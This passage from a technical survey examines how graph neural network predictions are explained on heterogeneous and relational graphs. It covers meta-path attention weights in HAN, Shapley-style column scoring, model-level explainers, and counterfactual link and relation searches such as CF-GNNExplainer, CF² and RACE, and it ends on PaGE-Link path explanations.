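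Kernel SHAP was typically 37 times faster than random orders, and the simplest method, replacing single columns, was 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues conclude that the simple method can often be used instead of Shapley values. They also proved that exact Shapley values for columns are intractable to compute even for a one-layer linear GNN, so faster code will not make them practical for larger databases. Like occlusion, the simple method can miss the importance of columns that carry the same information, because replacing either one may not change the prediction.

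The study scores only columns. It excludes primary and foreign keys because changing them would alter the graph's structure, so foreign-key links get no scores. These links can carry information by themselves. Even if every column in the race tables is replaced with a constant, a network that sums over neighbours can still count how many races a driver has entered. Low scores for all of a table's columns therefore do not show that the links to that table are unimportant. A high score for a column in a distant table implies that some chain of links carried its values to the prediction, but does not identify the chain.

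## Which node types and meta-paths matter

Some networks keep the information from each meta-path separate until late in the computation, so researchers can examine how much a prediction depends on, say, shared authors rather than shared subjects. The best known is the heterogeneous graph attention network (HAN), whose attention weights for meta-paths seem to show this directly.

### The two levels of attention in HAN

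HAN (Wang et al.) first converts the heterogeneous graph into one simpler graph per meta-path. The paper–author–paper graph directly links papers that share an author and omits the author nodes, so HAN assigns weights to neighbouring papers but not to individual authors. Each paper also counts as its own neighbour.

The first level of attention works inside one of these graphs. For a node $i$ and a meta-path $\Phi$, HAN computes a weight for each neighbour $j$ and adds up the neighbours' vectors with these weights:

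$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\sigma(a_\Phi^{\top}[h_i;\, h_j])\big)}{\sum_{k \in N_i^\Phi} \exp\big(\sigma(a_\Phi^{\top}[h_i;\, h_k])\big)} \qquad\qquad z_i^{\Phi} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i^{\Phi}} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the nodes' feature vectors after a linear transformation, $a_\Phi$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The fraction makes the neighbours' weights add up to 1. The result, $z_i^\Phi$, summarises what node $i$ receives along meta-path $\Phi$.

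The second level combines these summaries:

$$w_\Phi = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} q^{\top} \tanh(W z_i^{\Phi} + b) \qquad\quad \beta_\Phi = \frac{\exp(w_\Phi)}{\sum_{\Phi'} \exp(w_{\Phi'})} \qquad\quad z_i = \sum_\Phi \beta_\Phi\, z_i^{\Phi}$$

The learned parameters $q$, $W$ and $b$ are the same for all meta-paths. A classifier then turns $z_i$ into a score for each class.

The weights $\beta_\Phi$ add up to 1, and each one multiplies everything that comes in along its meta-path. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret $\beta_\Phi$ as its meta-path's contribution to the task. *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026), a survey, still describes the second level as learning how important the meta-paths are.

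To support this, Wang and colleagues clustered the nodes using one meta-path at a time and found that the meta-paths with better clusters also had larger weights. On DBLP, where the model has to predict each author's research area, author–paper–conference–paper–author had the largest weight. But this comparison covers only three meta-paths on DBLP and two on ACM, the graph of papers described earlier. The DBLP labels also came from the conferences each author had submitted to, so a meta-path through conferences was bound to be informative. Good clusters show that a meta-path is useful for the task, but not that the trained model relies on it.

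Their other results suggest that the exact meta-path weights matter little for accuracy. With the smallest training set on DBLP, HAN had a macro-F1 of 92.0 when all meta-paths were weighted equally, against 92.2 for the full model. (Macro-F1 is the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall.) In one of the ACM comparisons, equal weights scored slightly higher, at 90.0 against 89.5.

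### Why a large weight can go with a small contribution

The formulas give two reasons for caution. First, $w_\Phi$ is an average over all nodes, so every node has the same $\beta_\Phi$, and the weights can at best describe the model as a whole. They are identical for two papers even if the model classifies one by its co-authors' other work and the other by its subject.

Second, $\beta_\Phi$ is only one of two factors. With a linear classifier, the score of class $c$ is

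$$\text{score}_c = \sum_\Phi \beta_\Phi \,\big(C_c \cdot z_i^{\Phi}\big)$$

where $C_c$ holds the classifier's coefficients for that class. Suppose paper–author–paper has a weight of 0.7 and paper–subject–paper a weight of 0.3. If the products in brackets are 0.2 and 1.0, the two meta-paths add 0.14 and 0.30 to the score, so the one with the smaller weight contributes about twice as much.

Jiang and colleagues tested in 2026 whether this happens in trained models. They used two meta-paths on each of three graphs: ACM, DBLP and IMDB, a graph of films. Besides HAN, they trained a variant called HAN-GCN, which replaces the attention over neighbours with a fixed averaging rule. In HAN, this attention can compensate for poor meta-path weights by giving more weight to good neighbours. HAN-GCN can't compensate this way, so the role of the meta-path weights is easier to see.

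### Explaining one meta-path at a time

To test the weights, Jiang and colleagues needed a second measure of importance. Most explainers expect a graph with a single type of link, and merging all the meta-paths into one such graph would hide the differences between them. Their protocol, MetaXplain, lets existing explainers run on a meta-path model under three conditions:

- The explainer returns a separate explanation for each meta-path.
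- Every change to the input stays within the graph of one meta-path. On DBLP, deleting a link between an author and a paper would disturb both author–paper–author and author–paper–conference–paper–author, and the effect could not be assigned to either.
- The explainer measures each meta-path's contribution before the model combines them, for example by blanking out one meta-path and leaving the others intact. Otherwise, contributions that cancel each other out in the final score would go unnoticed.

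The second condition has a drawback. If three papers have the same sole author, the paper–author–paper graph contains a link between each pair. An explainer can delete the link between the first two papers and keep the other two links, but deleting authorships can't produce the same result, because removing the author from a paper cuts its links to both of the others. The explanations therefore describe the model's derived input, and an analyst who wants to know which database entries matter has to translate the explanations back into those entries.

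Jiang and colleagues applied five explainers in this way and compared each with random masks of the same type and sparsity. For GNNExplainer and the Shapley method GNNShap, the table gives the percentage of predictions that stay the same when the model receives only the explanation (1 minus Fidelity-, so higher is better).

| Dataset | Model | GNNExplainer | Random links and features | GNNShap | Random links |
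|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 88.2 | 85.8 | 94.8 | 87.6 |
| ACM | HAN-GCN | 60.6 | 72.4 | 80.8 | 73.8 |
| DBLP | HAN | 95.6 | 78.4 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| DBLP | HAN-GCN | 71.6 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| IMDB | HAN | 68.8 | 56.8 | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| IMDB | HAN-GCN | 65.2 | 60.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |

Most explainers usually beat the random masks. GNNShap beat them in all six settings, although its lead on DBLP with HAN-GCN is within the variation between runs. With HAN-GCN, GNNExplainer lost to random masks on both ACM and DBLP, by more than 20 points on DBLP. Jiang and colleagues attribute these losses to the cut-off that turns soft weights into a list of links, because a model that averages over neighbours is more sensitive to it.

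GNNExplainer also never beat the random masks on necessity, with a lower Fidelity+ in five settings and an equal one in the sixth. This is less surprising, since it searches for sufficient explanations. xPath, which was designed for heterogeneous graphs and searches for influential paths, beat random links on sufficiency in only one of the six settings.

### Attention and gradients over 100 training runs

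Jiang and colleagues compared each meta-path's attention weight with a gradient-based measure of its importance. For each test node, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of every node in the meta-path's graph and added up the sizes of these gradients. They then divided this sum by the total for both meta-paths and averaged the result over all test nodes to get each meta-path's share of the total importance.

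Each model was trained 100 times from different random starting points to check whether a meta-path's attention weight and gradient share rise and fall together. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing pairs of runs. A pair agrees if the run with the higher attention weight also has the higher gradient share, and tau is the proportion of pairs that agree minus the proportion that disagree.

| Dataset | Tau for HAN | Pairs that agree | Tau for HAN-GCN | Pairs that agree |
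|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.44 | 72% | 0.41 | 71% |
| DBLP | 0.05 | 53% | 0.60 | 80% |
| IMDB | 0.70 | 85% | 0.86 | 93% |

For HAN on DBLP, the correlation is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.43), while the other five are highly significant. Spearman's correlation, also based on ranks, shows the same pattern, with 0.07 for HAN on DBLP and between 0.56 and 0.96 elsewhere. Compared with HAN, HAN-GCN had much higher agreement on DBLP, somewhat higher agreement on IMDB and about the same on ACM. This mostly fits the idea that attention over neighbours weakens the connection between a meta-path's weight and its importance.

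The formula alone should produce some agreement. Since $\beta_\Phi$ multiplies everything that comes in along a meta-path, halving it roughly halves the gradients for that meta-path if nothing else changes. The high tau values are therefore weaker evidence for attention than they look, and the lack of correlation on DBLP is more surprising.

Tau also compares how attention and gradients rank the runs, not how they rank the meta-paths. If a meta-path's attention weight ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 over the runs while its gradient share ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, both can rank the runs in the same order. Tau would then be 1, even though attention and gradients disagree in every run about which meta-path matters more. Tau may also be close to 0 when the two measures agree. If both put a meta-path near 0.95 in every run, the runs differ only by small random amounts, so their rankings may not match. This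 could partly explain a low tau on DBLP, where one meta-path is far more useful than the other.

Jiang and colleagues say that their comparison measures whether attention and gradients are consistent with each other, not whether either is correct. On DBLP with HAN-GCN, where tau was 0.60, keeping the nodes with the highest gradients preserved 93.6% of predictions, the same as keeping random nodes. With HAN on the same dataset, where attention and gradients were unrelated, keeping the highest-gradient nodes preserved 94.4%, against 82.0% for random nodes. This gives the gradients some independent support in the one case where the two measures diverge.

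Each dataset also has only two meta-paths, which leaves little to rank. Because their weights add up to 1, knowing one gives the other. These results don't show how reliable the attention weights would be with twenty meta-paths, many of them overlapping.

### Overriding the weights and retraining the model

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues replaced the learned weights with fixed ones, putting all the weight on one meta-path, all of it on the other, or half on each. On ACM and DBLP, using only the better meta-path was nearly as accurate as using the learned weights, while using only the worse one was much less accurate. On IMDB, HAN-GCN had learned to put almost all the weight on one meta-path, but it did better with equal weights.

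The IMDB result is a separate issue from the correlation, because IMDB with HAN-GCN also had the highest tau of all. The attention weights there may well accurately describe a model that relies too heavily on one meta-path, but they would be a poor guide to which meta-paths carry information about a film's genre. Such weights are still usable for learning about the model, but not for learning about films or diseases.

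The last experiment tested whether high-gradient nodes contain enough information for the task. Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked nodes and measured accuracy twice, first with the original model and then with a new model trained on what was left. On ACM with HAN, the original model lost little accuracy on the smaller graph, and the retrained one stayed close to the full-graph accuracy even after most of the graph was removed. On IMDB with HAN-GCN, the original model's accuracy fell clearly. Retraining recovered much of the loss and sometimes gave higher accuracy than the full graph.

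Jiang and colleagues suggest that the explanation removes noise from the graph. This is plausible, but they did not retrain on randomly pruned graphs, so the gain could come from having fewer neighbours of any kind. The result does show that accuracy can drop after pruning either because the explanation left out something important or because the original model was not trained on pruned graphs and handles them badly. Retraining only partly separates these causes, since a new model may use information that the original did not.

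### Ranking meta-paths by their predictions

A more direct way to score a meta-path is to give the trained model nothing else and see whether its predictions change. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HiSE*, do this for every meta-path $k$ and compute

$$\gamma_k = -\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{y}_i \,\|\, \hat{y}_i^{(k)}\big) \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(\gamma_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\gamma_{k'})}$$

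where $\hat{y}_i$ contains the class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ those with meta-path $k$ alone. The KL divergence is 0 if the two are the same and grows as they move apart. In the terms used so far, $w_k$ measures whether a meta-path is sufficient. It doesn't measure necessity, so two meta-paths that carry the same information can both score well even if the model could do without either.

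HiSE then ranks node features, such as keywords, within each meta-path. It collects the nodes that the meta-path connects to the target and fits a linear model to predict the explained model's output from their features. A penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones show which features matter. HiSE multiplies these coefficients by $w_k$ and sums them over the meta-paths to get one overall ranking. The explanation can show that certain keywords matter mainly among papers with a common author, but it does not identify individual links.

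Li and colleagues tested the feature rankings by retraining classifiers on only the top 10 or 20 features and counting how often these classifiers reproduced the original prediction. HiSE scored highest in 13 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and number of features. For HAN on ACM with 20 features, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the next best method and 0.74 for random features. HiSE was also faster in that setting, taking 0.37 seconds per node, compared with 1.63 for GNNExplainer and 83.70 for HENCE-X, which searches for the best subset of features.

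The evidence for the meta-path weights is mixed. Li and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 99% between $w_k$ and HAN's own attention weights, which they count as accuracy. But Jiang and colleagues found HAN's weights to be an unreliable standard. With so few meta-paths, cosine similarity can also be high when the weights differ noticeably. Compared with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a similarity of 99%, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have a similarity of 89%.

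A better test added one or two meta-paths made of random links. Since these contain no information, a good explainer should give them almost no weight. HiSE gave them less than 3% in total for HAN and at most 12% for MAGNN, a related network that also uses the nodes in the middle of a meta-path.

The formula for $w_k$ can make two almost equally good meta-paths look very different, because it sums the divergence over all nodes before exponentiating. The ACM graph in this study has 4,025 papers, so if one meta-path's divergence is smaller by 0.001 per paper, the totals differ by about 4 and the weights come out as 98% and 2%. Because the sum covers every paper, $w_k$ is also the same for all predictions, like HAN's attention weights.

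### Explaining a whole class

If the weights describe the model as a whole, one can also ask directly what leads the model, in general, to classify an author as "database". An explanation of one prediction can only point to links around one node. Reading hundreds of these explanations may reveal a pattern, but the reader has to find it.

DiGNNExplainer, from Das and Heindorf (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, answers with an artificial graph for each class. On DBLP, it works as follows:

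1. Sample small connected pieces of the real graph, each with 10 to 15 nodes and at least one author.
2. Train a diffusion model on them. Such a model learns to undo random changes to node types and links, so it can start from noise and end with a graph that resembles the real ones.
3. Generate 1,536 graphs, and use further diffusion models to give their nodes realistic features, such as an author's keywords.
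4. Discard every graph with a link that the schema does not allow, such as one between an author and a conference. On DBLP, 231 graphs remained.
5. Run the explained model on these graphs and keep, for each class, the one containing the author with the highest probability for that class.

The explained model is used only to select the best of a few hundred plausible graphs, not to generate them, so the result may miss patterns that would score even higher under the model.

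When DiGNNExplainer explained HAN, its selected graphs had an average class probability of 0.999 on DBLP and 0.974 on IMDB. GNNInterpreter, the best earlier method, reached 0.561 and 0.394. Most of this gap arises because the earlier methods can't handle node features or several node types and had to explain a simpler model. When DiGNNExplainer explained a simpler model too, it scored 0.641 and 0.410. Node features also account for part of the high scores. Das and Heindorf train a separate feature generator on real authors from each research area, so a candidate graph may score highly because of its keywords, regardless of its links.

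Das and Heindorf also checked how realistic the selected graphs are by measuring how many of the real data's typical communities, meaning groups of closely connected nodes, appear in them. DiGNNExplainer's graphs contained 88% of these communities on DBLP and 91% on IMDB. A simpler graph generator produced IMDB graphs to which HAN assigned a probability of 0.999, but they contained only 36% of the communities. HAN can evidently be almost certain about graphs that look little like real ones. This matters to anyone who expects to use the model on unusual data, and an explainer that only deletes links from the observed graph would be unlikely to reveal it.

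The communities come from the dataset, though, not from the model. The generator learned to reproduce the data, so its explanations would contain a high share of communities even for a model that didn't use them.

A single graph per class also hides alternatives. In the example with five links, the highest-scoring graph would leave out only c2. It would correctly show which links favour the class, but not that a1 alone is enough.

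*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) allows for several routes to the same class. Exact patterns rarely repeat in large graphs with detailed node features, and a drawing of even a two-step neighbourhood can have thousands of nodes. The method therefore looks for typical nodes, using the vectors that the explained model computes. A node represents all the training nodes of the same predicted class that have it among their nearest neighbours. The method repeatedly picks the node that represents the most nodes not yet covered, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

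A large language model then writes a rule for each typical node and revises it until the rule separates the nodes which that typical node represents from others. A rule for a fraudulent account might be that it makes more than ten transactions a week, averages less than $100 per transaction, and differs from most of its neighbours in these respects. The rules are joined with "or" to explain the class. In a study, 60 participants preferred such text to drawings of subgraphs.

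The method was not designed for heterogeneous graphs, and its rules would need conditions on relations to express something like "shares a payment token with an earlier fraud". A rule can also match the model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. If most fraudulent accounts are new and also share payment tokens, a rule about account age can agree with nearly every prediction of a model that uses only the tokens.

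## Finding the fewest relations or links whose removal changes a prediction

A direct way to check whether a fraud model uses payment tokens is to delete a flagged transaction's payment-token links and run the model again. If the flag disappears, the prediction needed those links. Counterfactual explainers search for the smallest deletion that has this effect:

$$\min_{D \subseteq E} |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{class}(G \setminus D) \neq \text{class}(G)$$

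Here $G$ is the computation graph, $E$ is its set of links, and $D$ is the set of links to delete. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike in experiments that delete a fact and retrain the model.

### Searching link by link

A computation graph usually has too many subsets of links to try them all. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023) proves that finding the smallest set of link changes that flips a label is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely. The proof uses a graph where links can only be added, so it does not directly cover deletions, but explainers that delete links also rely on approximations.

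CF-GNNExplainer, from Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, turns GNNExplainer's goal around. It also learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every link, but it looks for links whose absence changes the class. In each round it deletes all links with a weight below 0.5, runs the model and computes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \big[\,\text{class unchanged}\,\big] \cdot \log P(y \mid G \setminus D) \;+\; \beta\,|D|$$

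where $y$ is the original class and the square bracket is 1 or 0, as before. While the class is unchanged, gradient descent lowers the probability of $y$. Once the class changes, only the size penalty remains. After up to 500 rounds, the method returns the smallest deletion that changed the class. Because it tests actual deletions along the way, it avoids the problem of a soft mask that works only before rounding.

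Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three artificial graphs with planted patterns. It found a counterfactual for 79%, 93% and 61% of the nodes, deleting an average of 1.5 to 2.4 links, depending on the graph. For nodes in the patterns, at least 94% of the explanations deleted only links in the pattern. Random deletion changed the predicted class of every node, but it needed an average of 503 links on the densest graph.

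A small deletion may break a pattern without showing what the pattern is. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, therefore introduced CF², which looks for links that are both necessary and sufficient. With $m_e$ as the weight of link $e$ in the explanation, it minimises

$$\sum_e m_e + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c\big)$$

$$L_f = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + P(y' \mid m) - P(y \mid m)\big)$$

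$$L_c = \max\big(0,\; \gamma + P(y \mid 1-m) - P(y' \mid 1-m)\big)$$

where $y'$ is the strongest competing class, $m$ stands for the graph with only the explanation and $1-m$ for the graph without it. $L_f$ is zero when the explanation alone gives $y$ a lead of at least $\gamma$, and $L_c$ is zero when the rest of the graph gives $y'$ such a lead. Tan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.6, which puts slightly more emphasis on sufficiency.

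On CiteSeer, a graph of 3,312 papers and their citations, removing CF²'s explanation changed 71.0% of predictions, and keeping only the explanation preserved 94.5%. The corresponding figures for CF-GNNExplainer were 69.5% and 82.0%. CF² was therefore mainly better at preserving predictions, but its explanations averaged 3.2 links, compared with 2.6 for CF-GNNExplainer.

Later comparisons are less favourable to CF². Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, found that CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for every test node on two citation graphs, Cora and PubMed, by deleting two or three links on average. CF² succeeded for 88% of nodes on PubMed but only 4% on Cora. Neither method reliably found the smallest set of deletions. If every deletion in a set is necessary, making only some of them never changes the predicted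 class. On Cora, the class stayed the same for only 7% of the subsets of CF-GNNExplainer's deletions and 10% of the subsets of CF²'s.

*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied CF-GNNExplainer and the counterfactual part of CF² to recommender systems, to find links whose deletion would push a recommended product out of a user's top three. On a graph of Amazon fashion purchases, CF-GNNExplainer succeeded in 45% of cases by deleting about one link. CF² succeeded in 54% but deleted about 25 links, although the average user in this graph has only five or six. On two larger graphs, CF² deleted tens of thousands of links.

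None of these searches accounts for link types. *PRINCE* (2019), which predates them all, finds counterfactual explanations on heterogeneous graphs. It identifies a provably smallest set of a user's own actions, such as purchases or ratings, whose removal replaces a recommended item. However, it explains a recommender based on PageRank, which scores items by random walks, and its efficient exact algorithm does not apply to GNNs.

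### Searching relation by relation

A graph can have millions of links and still only a handful of relations. RACE, from Yao and Zhao (2026), in *RACE*, takes advantage of this by trying every combination of relations before it considers single links:

1. Run the model without each possible subset of relations, starting with single relations and ending with all of them.
2. For each node, find the subsets whose removal changes its class, and return the one with the lowest cost. If there is none, report that no relation-level explanation exists.
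3. Delete the returned relations, then restore their links one at a time, starting with those that have the largest gradients. Delete a link again if restoring it brings back the original class.
4. Repeat step 3 until a complete pass restores nothing. The links still missing are the link-level explanation.

The cost of removing a set of relations $S$ has three parts:

$$C(S) = \Big(\; |S|,\;\; \frac{\text{links of } S \text{ in the computation graph}}{\text{all links in the computation graph}},\;\; M(G \setminus S) \;\Big)$$

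The margin $M$ is the probability of the original class minus that of the most probable other class, so it is zero or negative after a successful removal. RACE ranks subsets by number of relations, fewest first, and breaks ties by the share of links, then by the margin.

One run of the model gives predictions for all nodes, so the relation search takes the same number of runs however many predictions an analyst wants explained. $K$ relations have $2^K$ subsets, and Yao and Zhao put the total at $2^{K+1}$ runs, which is 16 for three relations, 2,048 for ten and about 2.1 million for twenty. The search took 0.1 seconds for three relations and 10.3 seconds for ten.

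Restoring links is slower because it has to proceed node by node. It took 1.5 to 6 minutes for each trained model, while the mask-based methods took 2 to 5 seconds. Yao and Zhao also stop after 128 runs per node. By then, 35% to 83% of the successful explanations had completed the restoration check, depending on the dataset. Removing the links in the remaining explanations still changes the prediction, but some of those links may be unnecessary.

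### The paper with five links again

The example paper has three relations and a score of 1.3, and the model classes it as "databases" if the score is above 0. Removing one relation at a time gives:

| Relation removed | Links removed | Score | Does the class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| written by | a1, a2 | -0.2 | yes |
| cites | c1, c2 | 1.0 | no |
| has keyword | k1 | 0.9 | no |

RACE returns "written by". Removing this relation deletes 40% of the links and gives a margin of -0.10, if a logistic function again turns scores into probabilities. Removing the authors and the keyword together would change the prediction more clearly, with a score of -0.6, but that takes two relations instead of one, so it ranks lower on the first criterion. The restoration step then restores nothing, because the score would be 1.0 with a1 back and 0.1 with a2 back. The link-level explanation is therefore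 also a1 and a2.

In a search over links, no single deletion changes the class, but deleting any of three pairs does: a1 with a2 (-0.2), a1 with c1 (-0.7) or a1 with k1 (-0.3). RACE reports only the first pair because it searches only within the chosen relation. All three pairs are also sufficient, so requiring both properties, as CF² does, still leaves three candidates. The CF² loss would favour a1 with c1, which has the widest margins.

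Deleting links from only one relation can also make the explanation larger than necessary. Suppose the paper had five minor co-authors contributing 0.06 each instead of a2 with 0.3. RACE would still choose "written by" and would end up deleting three links, a1 and two of the co-authors, even though deleting a1 and k1 would be enough to change the prediction.

The restoration check doesn't guarantee the smallest deletion either. Deleting a2, c1 and k1 gives a score of -0.2, and restoring any one of them brings back the prediction "databases". So this set passes the check, even though deleting two links can be enough. The gap may be small in practice. On artificial graphs small enough to try every deletion, the sets left after the check were as small as possible in 102 of the 107 cases that had a solution, and had one extra link in the other five.

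### How much RACE improves on CF²

Yao and Zhao trained a relational network with attention ten times on each of three datasets and explained its correct predictions on test papers. ACM has links for shared authors and shared keywords. Their version of Cora has citations and links between papers with a common neighbour in the graph. The third is a sample of 30,000 papers from ogbn-mag, a large academic graph, and has links for shared authors and citations. The strongest competitor was a version of CF² with separate masks for each relation. The table gives the percentage of predictions that each method changed.

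| | ACM | Cora | ogbn-mag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE's relation search alone | 18.2 | 33.7 | 16.7 |
| CF² | 21.6 | 45.8 | 16.8 |
| Full RACE, with a fallback | 22.4 | 48.4 | 18.2 |
| Gain of full RACE over CF² (percentage points) | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The relation search alone changes fewer predictions than CF² on all three datasets. The full method, RACE, changes more than CF² because it searches for individual links when no relation-level answer exists. The method description presents this link-level search as RACE's own, but the component breakdown identifies it as CF². The results fit the second account, since CF² changed no prediction that RACE missed. If the fallback is CF², RACE could not have scored lower than CF².

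The statistical test compares the two methods across ten training runs and gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.002, whenever RACE is ahead in all ten. With CF² as the fallback, RACE needs to change the prediction for only one additional paper per run to reach that value. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-values rise to as much as 0.062, above the usual limit of 0.05. RACE did change predictions that CF² did not, such as 109 on ACM over the ten runs, but these gains are little evidence of which search is better. CF²'s own success rate also varied far more than these gains between runs that differed only in random ordering, from 21.6% to 27.6% on ACM and from 45.2% to 68.7% on Cora.

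Yao and Zhao also report that RACE deletes a smaller share of the computation graph, by 1.9, 1.0 and 2.7 percentage points. For papers that go to the fallback, these averages use CF²'s mean share deleted. Among papers whose predictions both methods changed, RACE deleted less for 66% on ACM and 65% on ogbn-mag, but only 44% on Cora. A plain search over links, with the same restoration step but no relation phase, changed fewer predictions than RACE. On ACM papers where both succeeded, however, the link search deleted 3% of the links and RACE deleted 11%.

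The better argument for RACE is that it can name citations for one paper and shared authors for another, whereas HAN's meta-path weights are the same for every paper. On ogbn-mag, citations accounted for at least 68% of the relation-level answers in eight of the 20 classes, while shared authors accounted for 31% to 60% in five others. RACE also gives the same answer every time it is run on a given trained model. After retraining, the returned relations agreed in 78% of comparisons on ACM, 64% on Cora and 89% on ogbn-mag.

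### Predictions without a relation-level answer

For roughly two thirds to five sixths of the correct predictions, no removal of relations changes the class. On ACM, which has only two relations, the model gives the same class in these cases when shared authors, shared keywords or both are removed, so the words of the paper, which RACE never removes, are enough. The model may still use the links, because text and links can each be sufficient when they carry the same information. Adding links could change some of these predictions, and *ATEX-CF* (2026) argues for combining additions with deletions where deletions alone fail.

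The share also depends heavily on the model being explained. When Yao and Zhao replaced their network with an R-GCN, full RACE changed 78.5% of predictions on ACM instead of 22.4%. Even with their own network, it changed 69% of the least certain tenth of predictions but only 1.5% of the most certain tenth. Yao and Zhao think explanations matter most for predictions close to the decision boundary. That is debatable, since an analyst may have more reason to question a confident error. Yao and Zhao explain none of the network's errors, although it assigns only 56% of ACM papers to the correct one of 14 classes.

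Some predictions change when one relation is removed but not when all of them are. On ACM, removing a suitable subset of relations changed 18% of predictions, while removing both relations changed only 14%. This can happen if one relation lowers the score of the predicted class. Suppose a paper's score starts at 0.2, its authors add 1.5 and its citations subtract 0.8, for a total of 0.9. Removing the authors lowers the score to -0.6 and changes the class, but removing the citations too brings the score back to 0.2 and restores the class. An explainer that only tested removing both relations would miss this change.

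The main benchmarks test the search only weakly because two relations allow just three possible removals. On a more demanding version of ogbn-mag with four relations, the share of predictions with a relation-level answer rose from 17% to 27%, and full RACE changed 32.2% of predictions, compared with 29.9% for CF².

### What the model sees after a removal

Before any links are restored, the chosen relations make up 57% of the computation graph on ACM, 61% on Cora and 84% on ogbn-mag. The model probably saw few neighbourhoods with so much removed during training, so its prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar. Most deletion-based tests have this problem. Cora's common-neighbour links are also derived from its citations, so deleting every citation but keeping these links produces a graph that could not occur in real data.

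"Removing" a link can also mean two things, as with the zero weights in averaging networks described earlier. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish deleting a link, after which the network recomputes its attention weights, from silencing the message along it, which leaves the other weights unchanged. The two operations give the same result in networks that simply add up messages, but not in general in networks with attention or averaging.

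Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking of links for deleting links and another for silencing their messages, then scored both rankings under both operations. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better under the operation used to build it. All the tasks involved classifying whole graphs, but the distinction also applies to RACE, which silences messages. In Yao and Zhao's network, silencing a whole relation has the same effect as deleting it, because the network computes attention separately for each relation and no links in that relation remain to be reweighted. The effects differ when RACE restores only some of a relation's links, so the final set of links may fail to change the prediction if someone deletes them from the database.

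### Does the cheapest removal find the right relation?

Yao and Zhao also generated artificial graphs in which one known relation determines the labels. The other relations include a copy of its signal, one correlated with the labels only in the training data, and pure noise. They counted how often RACE returned exactly the relation that determines the labels.

| Number of relations | RACE's exact search | Greedy search | One relation chosen at random |
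|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 29% | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 15% | 29% | 10% |

With ten relations, the exact search is only slightly better than a random choice. The greedy search, which ranks relations by the size of their effect, does better throughout. Yao and Zhao attribute the difference to the cost function. If removing either the true relation or a noise relation changes the prediction, RACE returns whichever has fewer links, even if the other has a much larger effect. The copied signal may cause further misses, since the model can keep its prediction if one of the two copies remains.

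Yao and Zhao nevertheless conclude that the search recovers the relation the trained model relies on. Their measure of recovery equals the exact search's percentages in the table, so it also falls to 15% with ten relations. The exhaustive search does guarantee the removal that minimizes the stated cost. An analyst who wants to know which relation matters most should also compare how far each removal lowers the probability of the original class, which the same model runs already provide.

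## Explaining a predicted link by the paths that join its two ends

When a model predicts that a customer will like a product, a useful explanation has to show how the two nodes are connected. The explainers described so far do not guarantee this. One that returns the links with the highest weights may return some near the customer and others near the product, with no path joining them. The reader might then learn that the customer once bought cookies and that the product has 40 other buyers, but not how these facts are related.

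Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PaGE-Link*, therefore explain a predicted link by a few paths that run from one end to the other. In their main example, a shop's model predicts that user $u_1$ will like item $i_1$, and two paths connect them:

$$u_1 \to i_2 \to a_1 \to i_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_1 \to i_3 \to u_2 \to i_1$$

The first path goes through a shared attribute. The user bought item $i_2$, which shares attribute $a_1$ with $i_1$. The second goes through a similar user, $u_2$. Both users bought $i_3$, and $u_2$ also bought $i_1$. A shop could show either reason to a customer.

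### Fewer paths than subgraphs

Paths also make the search smaller. The computation graph of a predicted link has about twice as many links as that of a single node, and therefore vastly more subgraphs. Zhang and colleagues prove that paths are far rarer. Take a random graph with $n$ nodes in which a fixed share $d$ of all possible links exist. Let $Z$ be the expected number of paths between two given nodes and $S$ the number of subgraphs. Then

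$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{Z}{S} = 0$$

There are far fewer paths between two nodes than subgraphs because a path visits each node at most once. A path is therefore an ordering of some of the $n$ nodes, and the logarithm of the number of orderings grows like $n \log n$. A subgraph can include or leave out each link, so the number of subgraphs is $S = 2^{d\,n(n-1)/2}$, where $d$ is the fraction of node pairs that are linked. Its logarithm grows like $n^2$. Six nodes that are all linked to each other give 15 links and 32,768 subgraphs, but only 65 paths between any two of the nodes. Of those paths, 17 have three links or fewer.

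However, the proposition compares single paths with sets of links. An explanation usually contains several paths, and a set of paths is itself a subgraph. The search becomes easier only if the explainer ranks each path separately, and then it may miss two paths that matter only in combination.

### How PaGE-Link finds its paths

PaGE-Link builds on the learned mask of GNNExplainer and adds a preference for links that form good paths:

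1. Take the computation graph of the two end nodes, $s$ and $t$.
2. Remove every node with fewer than $k$ links, and repeat until all remaining nodes have at least $k$. The two end nodes always stay.
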